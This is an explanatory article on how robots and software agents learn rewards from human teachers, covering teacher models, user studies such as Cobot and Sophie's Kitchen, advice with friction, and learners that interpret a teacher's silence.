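# Adapting reward learners to human teachers versus training teachers to fit algorithms

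## How robots learn from human feedback and what user studies found

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a person teaches a machine what to do by reacting to its behaviour, demonstrating the task or choosing between alternatives. The person is the teacher, and the robot or software agent, together with its algorithm, is the learner. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot specify the goal in advance. Private homes are the standard example because households differ in how they want their rugs, dishes and medicine handled. In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Gombolay considers adults with mild cognitive impairment, whose families often cannot afford a nurse at home and would have to teach a helper robot without a roboticist present.

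To interpret feedback, a learner must assume something about how the teacher produces it. User studies since 2000 have shown that many of these assumptions are false. Some researchers respond by adapting the learner, and others by training the teacher.

### States, actions and rewards

For example, a robot might have to carry laundry to the washing machine through a room with a pale rug. A state describes everything relevant at one moment: where the robot is, whether its wheels are muddy, and whether it holds the basket. An action is a move the robot can make, such as one step forward. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function represents what the teacher wants by scoring states or actions, perhaps with +10 for reaching the machine and −5 for each step on the rug.

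*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes the usual mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. It adds the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ that reduces the value of later rewards. The value of an action is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives rewards from its environment and tries actions until it finds a policy with a high total reward. In the laundry example, the environment supplies no reward because the reward function is in the owner's head.

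A teacher can communicate what they want to a robot in several ways. Evaluative feedback signals approval or disapproval of what the robot did. A demonstration shows the robot how to do the task, for instance by steering it along the right route. A preference is a choice between two stretches of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) used a small grid world containing a rug to show that these inputs carry different information. When a teacher prefers a route around the rug to a route across it, and both end at the goal, the choice rules out every reward function that makes the rug a good place to be, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the same detour also rules out reward functions that make the goal bad, because the teacher could have gone elsewhere.

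### The teacher model inside the learner

Suppose the learner starts with some degree of belief P(r) in each candidate reward function r, and then observes a piece of feedback c. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

After receiving feedback c, a Bayesian learner's belief in a reward function r is proportional to its prior belief in r times P(c | r), the probability that a teacher who wanted r would give that feedback. P(c | r) is called the teacher model. It is a claim about a person, so it can't be obtained by measuring the robot's surroundings. If the claim is false, the calculation still runs but produces the wrong beliefs. Many learners never compute Bayes' rule, but their designers have still assumed something about when people give feedback.

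The most common teacher model is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, teacher, who picks better options more often but not always:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

The sum runs over all the teacher's options c′, and β measures how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows the mistakes disappear. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this family of models to 1920s psychology and to economics. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a learner that assumes the teacher's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and assumes as little as possible beyond that. A wider margin means a smaller β. When applied to demonstrations, the formula describes a literal teacher, who simply does the task well, and leaves out the pedagogic teacher, who chooses behaviour to inform the learner.

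The robot offers two routes, and a teacher who wants to protect the rug values the detour at 1 and the crossing at 0. This teacher picks the detour with a probability of 73 per cent if β = 1 and 99.3 per cent if β = 5. The learner considers two reward functions, "protect the rug" and "hurry", which reverses the values, and starts by treating them as equally likely. After the teacher picks the detour once, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives "protect the rug" a probability of 73 per cent, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.3 per cent.

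That confidence is misplaced when the teacher's β is really 1. Such a teacher has about an 18 per cent chance of answering at least two of three such questions wrongly, and the β = 5 learner will then be more than 99 per cent sure that the owner wants it to hurry. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating β instead of assuming it helps. Even so, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about tuning AI models on people's choices between outputs, still treats the Boltzmann teacher with a fixed β as the standard approach.

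### One press of a button

The robot steps around the rug and the owner presses "good". What should the learner conclude?

The robot might treat the press as reward to accumulate. The widely used Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose all estimates start at zero, with a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. A press worth 1 raises the estimate for that step to 0.5. The next time the robot makes the move that leads to that step, the estimate for the earlier move rises to 0.225 without another press. The robot comes to favour whatever leads to presses, so the owner has to balance praise and blame across whole sequences of actions. If the robot makes a mess and then cleans it up in ten praised steps, the blame for the mess has to outweigh all ten rounds of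 praise, or the robot will learn to make messes. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues raise this objection in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* and doubt that untrained people balance their feedback this way.

Cederborg and colleagues' own learner treats the press as a label marking the action as right or wrong in that state, and gives no credit to earlier moves. It assumes that each verdict is correct with probability C, set at 0.7. Before any verdict, the action is good with probability 0.5. One "good" raises that to 0.7 and two raise it to about 0.84, while a "good" and a "bad" cancel out. The calculation treats verdicts as independent, which they admit is an approximation, since someone who misjudges a situation once may well misjudge it again.

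The owner may also have pressed "good" just to be encouraging. If she would have pressed it whatever the robot did, the press is equally likely after a good or bad action, and the learner's belief should stay at 0.5. A less extreme owner might praise 90 per cent of good actions and 60 per cent of bad ones, and press "bad" otherwise. One "good" from her should raise the belief only to 0.6, whereas one "bad" should cut it to 0.2. Her blame is more informative than her praise, so a learner with C = 0.7 overrates her praise and underrates her blame.

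Jeon and colleagues describe another interpretation of feedback, in which people judge the robot against their expectations. Someone who expected little of the robot could therefore praise a step that someone with higher expectations would criticize.

### What people did when they taught

An early test took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual house where members met to chat. *Cobot* describes a software agent of the same name that Isbell, Shelton and colleagues installed in the house's living room. From May to October 2000, Cobot chose one of nine actions every few minutes, which included staying silent, raising a topic, introducing two members to each other and starting a "roll call", a local word game. Anyone in the room could respond by typing "reward" or "punish", and a hug or a spank also counted, but for less. Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received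 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

Cobot's average reward fell, which would usually mean that a reinforcement learner had failed to improve, but its behaviour moved towards what its most active teachers wanted. One of them, User M, gave feedback 594 times and liked roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for M chose a roll call with probability 0.99, compared with 0.22 for random choice, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls whenever M was in the room. Even so, M gave feedback less often over time.

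Isbell and colleagues suggest that reward fell because satisfied people stop giving feedback and because tastes change as a novelty becomes irritating. Their best evidence for the first explanation comes from M and one other heavy user, they concede that changes in taste are hard to quantify, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the same community. Still, the evidence is enough to show that reward can fall without a fall in satisfaction.

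The members also differed greatly in how often they gave feedback. Most of them (218 of 254) did so 20 times or fewer, while 15 did so 50 times or more. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the project, reports that people had very different ideas of what their rewards and punishments did. Some rewarded or punished Cobot for its scripted replies, which were not part of the learning system, and the system credited that feedback to Cobot's most recent learned action.

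In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied the question in the laboratory by having 18 people train a simulated kitchen robot. Participants gave more praise than blame, even early on when the robot was still making mistakes, and many tried to use rewards to steer what it would do next. Najar and Chetouani call advice about future actions guidance and reserve "feedback" for comments on past ones, but the kitchen robot's algorithm could not tell them apart. Feedback grew more frequent over most of the session, instead of fading as it had in LambdaMOO. LambdaMOO's members were there to chat and had months to get bored, whereas the kitchen participants had a single session and earned more if the robot learned. Both results may therefore be right, and a learner cannot safely assume that feedback will either fade or increase.

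The difficulties also arise outside rich social settings. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) mentions an experiment in which people failed to teach simple learners to follow a trail across a grid of nine squares. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between what teachers intend and how the robot learns.

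### Changing the learner or changing the teacher

In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey argues that algorithms should be based on how people teach. Someone who wants a robot to move the laundry may never use one that requires them to study reinforcement learning first. Hints about what to do next are also useful evidence if the learner has a model that can interpret them, and telling teachers not to give hints discards that evidence.

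In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz point out that research had concentrated on improving the learner and neglected the teacher. This matters because, mathematically, even a learner that chooses its own examples can never learn faster than one with an ideal teacher, and it may be slower. Untrained people do not reach that ideal because they do not know the algorithm, but participants who had the best strategy explained to them taught much faster.

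Teachers can more easily work out how a learner behaves if it follows a short, regular rule. Some people in the kitchen study noticed on their own that one kind of reward had no special effect, and stopped using it. A learner with an elaborate model of its teacher is probably harder to predict, and so harder to teach deliberately. Explanations from the robot can also help. In a user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm gave people an explanation before they demonstrated a task, and the researchers compared the results with unguided demonstrations.

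Few researchers favor only adapting the learner or only training the teacher. Cakmak and Thomaz want both, and Losey also works on signals that show the teacher what the robot has not yet understood. Robustness and scalability matter most when choosing between these approaches.

A reward learner is robust if it still works well when its assumptions about the teacher are wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a bad teacher model may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options the teacher had. For example, a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because she could not assess the cheaper one on its merits, and the robot infers that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the learner moves towards the opposite of the true reward.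 *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead and so goes to a poor reward nearby instead of a better one farther away. A Boltzmann learner infers that the poor reward cannot be much worse than the better one. Across the paper's simulations, using the wrong teacher model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the teacher and the learner's model of the teacher can lead to a very wrong reward. This result relies on a contrived teacher who behaves oddly on exactly the actions in the data. For teachers who meet a further condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence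 between the model and the person, so halving the divergence halves the bound. The condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never shifts them towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. The bound also covers only the parameters, and a new environment can turn a small error in the reward into bad behaviour. Training the teacher does not remove the need for robustness, because people may misunderstand the lesson or stop following it.

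A remedy scales well if it takes little extra work to apply to a new teacher, task or algorithm. Every new owner has to spend time on a lesson, and a new algorithm may need a new lesson. A teacher model spares owners that effort, but people differ, and fitting a model to each of them takes data. Gombolay cites pilots who flew the same task so differently that learning a separate policy from each was more practical than pooling their data, but objects that every owner would then have to train a robot from scratch. Isbell and colleagues had already run into this problem with Cobot. They gave each member a separate learner, partly so that heavy users like M could not dominate, and most members then provided too little feedback for Cobot to detect any strong preference.

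## Sophie's Kitchen: redesigning the interface after watching people teach

Thomaz and colleagues asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. The kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another. To succeed, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. After a disastrous move, such as putting the eggs in the oven, Sophie receives a reward of −1 and starts again. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

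Sophie used ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, and chose at random among the actions whose estimated values were close to the highest. Early in training, nearly all the estimates were equal, so its choices were mostly random. The player could use a slider to send any reward from −1 to 1 at any time, and Sophie kept acting without waiting for one. The player could also click on an object while sending a reward to indicate what the reward was about. These clicks did not affect learning, and Thomaz and colleagues included them only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

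### What players used the slider for

Q-learning credits a reward to the action the agent has just taken, even if the player meant to encourage the next one. Suppose Sophie turns to face the shelf, and the player, who wants it to pick up the empty bowl next, clicks on the bowl and sends +1. If both estimates start at zero, the value of turning rises to 0.3 and the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero.

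Fifteen of the 18 players did something like this, rewarding the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to use next. For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. Clicking on objects may have encouraged this, because it let players point at what they wanted. But they gave hints even though the instructions had said plainly that they could send feedback and could not tell Sophie what to do. The players were not all novices, and rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

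On average, 69.8 per cent of rewards were positive. Some of these were probably meant as guidance, because a hint to use the bowl counts as a positive reward. Thomaz and colleagues offer two other explanations. Players may have been encouraging Sophie, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from praise. Alternatively, they may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. More recently, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) started from the hypothesis that a cute robot attracts even more praise.

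### A separate button for guidance

The next version of the game kept the left mouse button for rewards, but right-clicking an object now sent a guidance message telling Sophie to attend to it. Sophie paused before each action, and if a guidance message arrived during the pause, it chose at random among the available actions involving that object. The rule for updating values stayed the same.

Right-clicking the bowl makes Sophie try something with it, and the player can then reward or punish the result. The click itself doesn't change the value estimates, so a mistaken hint usually wastes just one action. If the player sends the hint as a reward instead, the wrong action gets lasting credit.

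Players taught Sophie much faster with the extra button. She needed 39 per cent fewer actions, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of a 2008 paper in which Thomaz and Breazeal brought their kitchen experiments together. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) also reports fewer failed attempts and an earlier first success. To estimate the best possible gain, Thomaz had an expert train 20 agents by a strict protocol, with and without guidance. Thomaz then found significant improvements among untrained players too. The comparison is between whole interfaces, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from Sophie being able to use the hints and how much came from players mixing fewer hints into the slider feedback.

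### Encouragement, and a response to blame

If players praise Sophie to keep its spirits up, they need a separate way to encourage it. Thomaz and colleagues planned a channel to separate "That was good!" from "Doing good Sophie!". MacQuarrie describes the resulting experiment, in which players could direct a reward at Sophie itself, and reports that the amounts of positive and negative reward evened out. This change in the rewards people gave doesn't show whether Sophie learned any faster. An even balance is also only a rough sign of accurate feedback, because a learner that is mostly right should receive mostly praise.

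The undo response addresses the other explanation, that players stopped using blame because nothing happened when they did. Suppose Sophie picks up the eggs at the wrong moment and the player sends −1. In the original game, the estimate for that action falls from zero to −0.3, which will matter the next time Sophie is in the same situation, but Sophie is still holding the eggs and may well carry them to the oven. In the undo version, the estimate falls by the same amount, and Sophie then puts the eggs down. Any reward below −0.25 triggers a reversal if the last action has one. Turning left reverses turning right, and putting down reverses picking up, but Sophie cannot undo using an object, such as cracking eggs into a bowl.

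Thomaz tested this online with 97 people. Average failures per training session fell from 6.9 to 4.4, and failures before the first successful cake fell from 6.4 to 3.9. Sophie reached that first cake in 165 actions instead of 209. Total training actions fell by 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. MacQuarrie adds that undo helped players feel that Sophie was not ignoring their negative rewards. Sophie could have improved even if the players had not felt this, since backing out of a bad position keeps her away from disasters however people give praise.

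Undo assumes that blame means "go back", but sometimes it means "you haven't finished". If a player were annoyed that Sophie had picked up the flour and not yet used it, Sophie would respond to the blame by putting the flour down again. Thomaz used the opposite interpretation in Leonardo, a physical robot with an expressive face. When Leonardo performs a task and the person responds that it is not quite right, the robot leaves things as they are and waits for the person to lead it through the missing steps. Thomaz thinks a learner will probably need both responses. It cannot tell from a negative number on a slider which one the teacher wants.

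### Showing the teacher where help is needed

Many of the original players correctly described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once. A Q-learning agent explores fairly randomly, and the results often become visible only when it restarts after a failure. The players had to work this out by watching, which is how Thomaz and colleagues explain why players gave more feedback as the session went on. But the algorithm would have benefited more from early rewards.

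Gaze shows the player some of the learner's state. In this version, Sophie first finds the actions whose estimated values are close to the highest, then looks for one second at the object each action involves. If there is only one such action, it glances and acts, but if there are four, it may look at several objects in turn, which shows the player that it is uncertain and what it is considering. The gaze doesn't change how Sophie learns from a reward or a hint.

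Thomaz compared players who had only the guidance button with players who also saw Sophie's gaze. Without gaze, players sent 85 per cent of their guidance when Sophie had three or fewer leading candidates and 36 per cent when it had three or more. With gaze, the figures were 79 and 48 per cent. Each pair adds up to more than 100 because guidance sent when there were exactly three candidates counts in both figures. Subtracting the overlap, the share sent when Sophie had only one or two candidates, and so needed guidance least, was 64 per cent without gaze and 52 per cent with it. The share sent when Sophie had more than three was 15 per cent without gaze and 21 per cent with it.

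However, Sophie looked around for longer when it was uncertain between many candidates, which lengthened the pause and gave players more time to send guidance. In the other group the pause was always the same length, so the extra time may explain some of the shift. The experiment also measured when people gave guidance, and better timing does not guarantee faster learning.

An experiment with the robot Leonardo gives some further support. People taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For some of them, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes and shrugged to signal confusion, and for the rest it did neither. Across the 18 people in the analysis, the average time was 105 seconds with these cues and 176 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In sessions with at least two errors, the average was 112 seconds with the cues and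 293 without. In sessions with at most one error, the cues made no useful difference (90 seconds with them, 82 without). This fits the idea that the cues help people notice and repair mistakes. But each condition had only nine people even before the sessions were split by number of errors, and the cues may have affected who ended up in the group with more errors. Later researchers applied the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations.

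### Why a new channel changes both sides

The guidance button adapts the learner to its teachers, because Sophie can now use hints that people were already sending through the reward slider. It also changes how people teach, without requiring them to study the algorithm. When players give hints with the guidance button instead of the slider, the remaining rewards are closer to judgements of the last action, which is how Q-learning treats them.

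A separate button for encouragement could make a large difference for the owner from the laundry example, whose "good" raised the probability that an action was right from 50 per cent to only 60. If most of her praise for bad actions was encouragement, and with the new button she praises only 10 per cent of bad actions but still 90 per cent of good ones, one "good" raises the probability to 90 per cent. Her blame is just as reliable, so giving praise and blame equal weight is no longer a mistake, and the learner doesn't have to change.

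The example assumes that the player uses the right channel for each message. If a player right-clicks on the tray to praise Sophie for filling it, Sophie will treat the click as a request to do something else with the tray. Players of the original game could notice that their clicks on objects did nothing, but it is probably harder to notice that a click does something slightly different from what they meant.

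### Advice that keeps going

Sophie's guidance button affects one action at a time. Someone who tells a robot to go right usually expects it to keep going right for a while, and Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed a learner around that expectation. Their analogy is a child on roller skates. Spoken advice acts as a push, which the agent obeys immediately, and friction gradually brings the push to an end, after which the agent goes back to its own reinforcement learning. In the algorithm, friction is simply a number of steps:

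S = Δt × U

Here Δt is how many seconds a piece of advice should last, and U is how many steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with a Δt of two to eight seconds. At two steps per second, advice that lasts 2.5 seconds covers five steps, so the teacher can say "right" once instead of five times.

The agent also remembers the advice for each state it passes through and follows it again whenever it returns there. New advice replaces old advice. Remembered advice always overrides the agent's own estimates, because Krening and Feigh found that people became more frustrated when an agent followed their advice only some of the time.

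This rule gives the teacher control, but the agent earns somewhat less reward. In Radiation World, the test game, the agent has to find an injured person and bring them to the exit. With two instructions from a simulated teacher, "down" and then "right", the agent finished in 10 steps and scored 102, on a route that ran next to the radiation. With four instructions, it took a safer 12-step route and scored 100. An agent that treated advice only as a way to speed up its learning would eventually drift towards the 102-point route, whatever its teacher preferred. The teacher may care more about radiation than the researcher who wrote the scoring rule did.

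Krening and Feigh then asked 24 people to train both this advice agent and one that used policy shaping, the labelling method in Cederborg and colleagues' learner, with half starting on each. Participants found the advice agent less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used what they said. It also took less time to train and earned more reward, while the number of instructions people gave did not differ significantly. Participants attributed their frustration to feeling powerless, to complicated instructions and to agents that did not respond immediately or made choices that were hard to understand. They did not mention training time or reward, so measuring only those would have missed what bothered them.

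It is less clear how much of this is due to the physics. "Right" picks out one of four directions, while "bad" only rules one out. People training the advice agent also needed only four words, whereas the other agent relied on software trained on film reviews to sort free speech into praise and criticism. Either difference could explain much of the advantage. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer to give directions in a navigation task, but weaker evidence for friction in particular.

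The simulations test friction directly and show what happens when its assumption is wrong. A simulated teacher gave advice on a random 20 per cent of steps. When each piece of advice lasted five steps, the agent did better at first than when it lasted one, but worse in later episodes. The advice had carried over into squares next to a wall, and the agent kept walking into the wall. Krening and Feigh reply that a human teacher would see this and correct it quickly. That is likely while the teacher is watching. Once the teacher has left, the agent can't learn to avoid the wall, because it follows remembered advice over anything it discovers for itself.

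### Channels that are still missing

The kitchen and the radiation game both gave people a fixed set of messages to send. *Teaching is a Process* asked what people would do with no interface. Its 34 participants watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One was a cleaning robot that had to avoid breaking vases, and the other was an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to within a patient's reach. After each video, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn, which produced 204 answers.

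The answers contained five kinds of signal. Many robot learners already accept at least one of the first three, which are evaluative feedback, corrective advice and demonstrations. Participants also wanted to share information, such as a map showing the cleaning robot where the dirt and furniture were. Some chose to withhold help so that the robot could work things out or show that it had learned. Sophie's two mouse buttons cover feedback and a limited form of advice. A Q-learning agent has no way to take in the fact that there is a vase in the corner, so a person who knows this can only wait until the robot approaches the vase and then punish it.

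Some participants did not want to send the robot a message and instead proposed better sensors, a clip-like hand for gripping the medication, or a room with fewer vases. The paper describes these people as acting as engineers and designers, and argues that most interfaces only let people act as coaches, who react to what the robot does. It organizes these findings into a framework called TOSS, which stands for the triggers that prompt a person to step in, their objectives, the signals they choose and their overall strategy.

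The study deliberately keeps participants from interacting with a robot, on the grounds that teachers adapt to a live robot's flaws. That makes it a good source of ideas for teaching channels, but none of the suggestions were tried on a robot. Sophie's players revised their methods once they saw what worked, and these participants might have done the same. A broad question about how to help also encourages people to propose new hardware when they would have been content to say "left a bit" to a real robot.

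### What each channel costs

A new teacher can use an extra channel with little preparation. Sophie's players needed only a few lines of instruction, and the learner could use their hints without first collecting data on each player. Changing the algorithm also takes fairly little work. Guidance and undo affect which action the agent tries, so they should work with other learners that choose among discrete actions, and Krening and Feigh note that their method does not depend on the particular form of Q-learning used.

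A new task takes more work. Guidance and gaze require somebody to specify which object each action involves, and undo requires somebody to specify which action reverses each one. This is easy in a kitchen with a handful of actions but much harder for an arm that moves several joints continuously, and some outcomes, such as a broken vase, can't be reversed. Spoken advice needs a link from each word to an action, and a new friction setting if the robot moves at a different speed. Using information such as a map would require a learner that can represent the room.

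The experiments also tested these features more or less one at a time, so they tell us little about how well a person would manage them all together. Each added feature gives the teacher another chance to put a message in the wrong place and makes silence harder to interpret. A player who sends no guidance may think Sophie is doing well, or may have forgotten that the right mouse button sends it.

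## What a teacher's silence means: inferring a convention or imposing one

A teacher who says nothing after a robot acts may be satisfied, disappointed or distracted. A learner that turns feedback into numbers usually records praise as +1, blame as −1 and silence as 0. Zero is better than blame but worse than praise, so, as Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing*, it is unclear whether the learner should keep the action or try another.

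The learner could infer what silence means from each teacher's behaviour, or someone could tell teachers in advance how the learner will interpret it. Loftin and colleagues built learners that infer the meaning from behaviour, while Cederborg and colleagues varied both the instructions to teachers and the learner's interpretation of silence in one experiment.

### Four training strategies

Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog gets something right and do nothing when it gets something wrong, so no treat means "wrong". If an owner only ever scolds, no scolding means "right". Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe such habits with μ+, the probability that the teacher stays silent after an action they judge correct, and μ−, the probability that they stay silent after one they judge incorrect.

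A balanced teacher usually responds to both correct and incorrect actions, so the probabilities of silence after each, μ+ and μ−, are both below one half. A reward-focused teacher usually praises correct actions and ignores mistakes (low μ+, high μ−), while a punishment-focused teacher usually punishes mistakes and ignores correct actions (high μ+, low μ−). An inactive teacher rarely responds.

The model also includes ε, the probability that the teacher misjudges the action. Together, the three numbers give the probability of each response:

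| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

Silence has two terms because a teacher can judge the action correctly and say nothing, or misjudge it and say nothing.

Praise is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, whatever the values of μ+ and μ−. With ε = 0.05, that is 19 times, and punishment is equally strong evidence that the action was incorrect. The teacher's strategy therefore affects only the meaning of silence. This keeps the model simple, but the model can't describe the owner in the laundry example, who praised 60 per cent of bad actions to be encouraging and rarely blamed good ones. To describe her, it would need separate error rates for praise and blame.

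### Learning from one silence

Loftin and colleagues' first learner, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), puts these probabilities into Bayes' rule. They tested it in a game in which a cartoon dog guards a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. Only one direction is correct for each point, and SABL starts by giving all four directions the same probability, 25 per cent.

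Suppose the dog runs up and a reward-focused teacher, with μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, says nothing. If up was correct, the probability of silence was 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If up was incorrect, it was 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. So

P(up is correct | silence) = (0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.05

The probability of each of the other three directions rises to about 32 per cent, and the dog will try one of them the next time a rat appears at that point. Two silences from this teacher are stronger evidence against an action than one explicit punishment.

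With a punishment-focused teacher (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1), the same silence would raise the probability that up is correct from 25 to 67 per cent. The probability would stay at 25 per cent with a balanced teacher who is silent 10 per cent of the time whether the action is right or wrong.

### Inferring the strategy

SABL requires the teacher's strategy as an input before training. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) learns it during training from situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the right answer.

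Suppose the dog ran up for a rat on the left and heard nothing, then ran left for the same rat and received praise several times. The learner can now tell that the earlier silence followed a mistake. The probability of silence after a mistake is 0.10 for the balanced teacher above, 0.86 for the reward-focused teacher and 0.14 for the punishment-focused teacher. If the learner initially considers the three equally likely, that silence raises the probability that the teacher is reward-focused from 33 to 78 per cent. When the dog next runs up for an unfamiliar rat and hears nothing, the learner's belief that up was correct falls from 25 to about 10 per cent. It would have fallen to 5 per cent if the learner had known for certain that the teacher was reward-focused.

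In the cornfield game, I-SABL considers every combination of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1. It starts with a guess at the right policy, works out which strategies would explain the feedback under that guess, uses them to reinterpret the silences, and revises the policy. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. For each rat position, it picks the action with the highest value of

α × (praise − punishments) + β × silences

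where the counts cover the times the dog tried that action for that rat. The learner calculates α and β from the whole training history. If silence seems to follow correct actions, β is positive and silence counts in an action's favour, and if it seems to follow mistakes, β is negative. Without enough explicit feedback, the learner may settle on a policy and a strategy that fit each other but are both wrong.

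### What teachers did with silence

In two online studies, 105 volunteers completed at least one training session. Loftin and colleagues classified 125 sessions as reward-focused, 93 as balanced, 6 as punishment-focused and 3 as inactive. Their earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, labels these counts as participants, but the 2015 account makes clear that they are sessions, and one person could contribute several.

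Loftin and colleagues recruited partly from dog-training forums, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. When they recruited through Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused. These figures exclude sessions in which the learner got less than half of the task right. This exclusion probably removed some teachers who gave little feedback, because some learners ignored silence and would have learned slowly from them. Even so, a convention common among dog trainers is clearly not universal.

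Some people also changed strategy during a session. In the first volunteer study, about 85 per cent of sessions had the same strategy in both halves, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, then punished mistakes once it had learned. Silence after a mistake meant something different late in that session than it had early on, but I-SABL assumes one strategy throughout.

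### How much the learners gained

In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions. A learner that averaged numerical rewards and ignored silence learned it in 17 per cent, and one that counted silence as zero reward, much as Cobot did, learned it in 19 per cent. However, this version of SABL assumed a balanced teacher with μ+ = μ−, so silence did not change its beliefs either. Its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback.

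The second study tests the value of interpreting silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the SABL that assumed a balanced teacher. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the task right, and I-SABL did better only after that, as expected, because it first has to identify the teacher's strategy. The participants also suited I-SABL well, since only four had no experience of training dogs and about three quarters of sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. The gain would probably have been smaller with the mostly balanced teachers on Mechanical Turk.

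Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers on a 15-by-15 grid to measure how much feedback the learners needed. Each learner had to identify the teacher's goal from 48 possibilities and whether to avoid one, both or neither of two kinds of obstacle, which made 192 possible policies. The table gives the average number of steps and explicit responses before the learner identified the right policy.

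| Learner | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|
| SABL, assuming the right strategy | 65 steps, 51 responses | 51 steps, 11 responses |
| I-SABL | 69 steps, 54 responses | 76 steps, 15 responses |
| SABL, assuming a balanced teacher | 153 steps, 71 responses | 191 steps, 37 responses |
| SABL, assuming the opposite strategy | Failed in most runs | Failed in most runs |

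I-SABL needed 24 per cent fewer responses from the reward-focused teacher than the learner that ignored silence, and 60 per cent fewer from the punishment-focused one. The 24 per cent figure is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. With a balanced teacher, the two learners needed almost the same number of responses. The conditions were favourable because the simulated teachers followed exactly the model the learners assumed.

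The failures in the bottom row show the harm in assuming the wrong convention. In the cornfield, suppose the teacher is reward-focused but SABL assumes they are punishment-focused. The dog runs the wrong way, the teacher stays silent, and SABL's belief that this direction is correct rises from 25 to 67 per cent. The dog therefore runs the same way next time, and if the teacher is silent again, the belief rises to 93 per cent. The dog keeps repeating the mistake, and a teacher who rarely punishes is unlikely to correct it. A learner that ignores silence is slower than one that interprets it correctly, but much safer than one that interprets it backwards.

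### Policy shaping

Cederborg and colleagues' learner, which treats each press as a verdict on a single action, uses policy shaping, a method that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping*. If d is the number of positive judgements of an action in a given state minus the number of negative ones, and C is again the probability that a judgement is correct, then the probability that the action is good is

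C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.7, two favourable judgements give 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84, as in the earlier example. The learner multiplies this result by the probability its own reinforcement learning gives the action, then rescales so that all the actions' probabilities add up to one. If its own learning gives four directions equal probability and the teacher has judged only "left", twice favourably, the probability of going left rises from 25 to 36 per cent.

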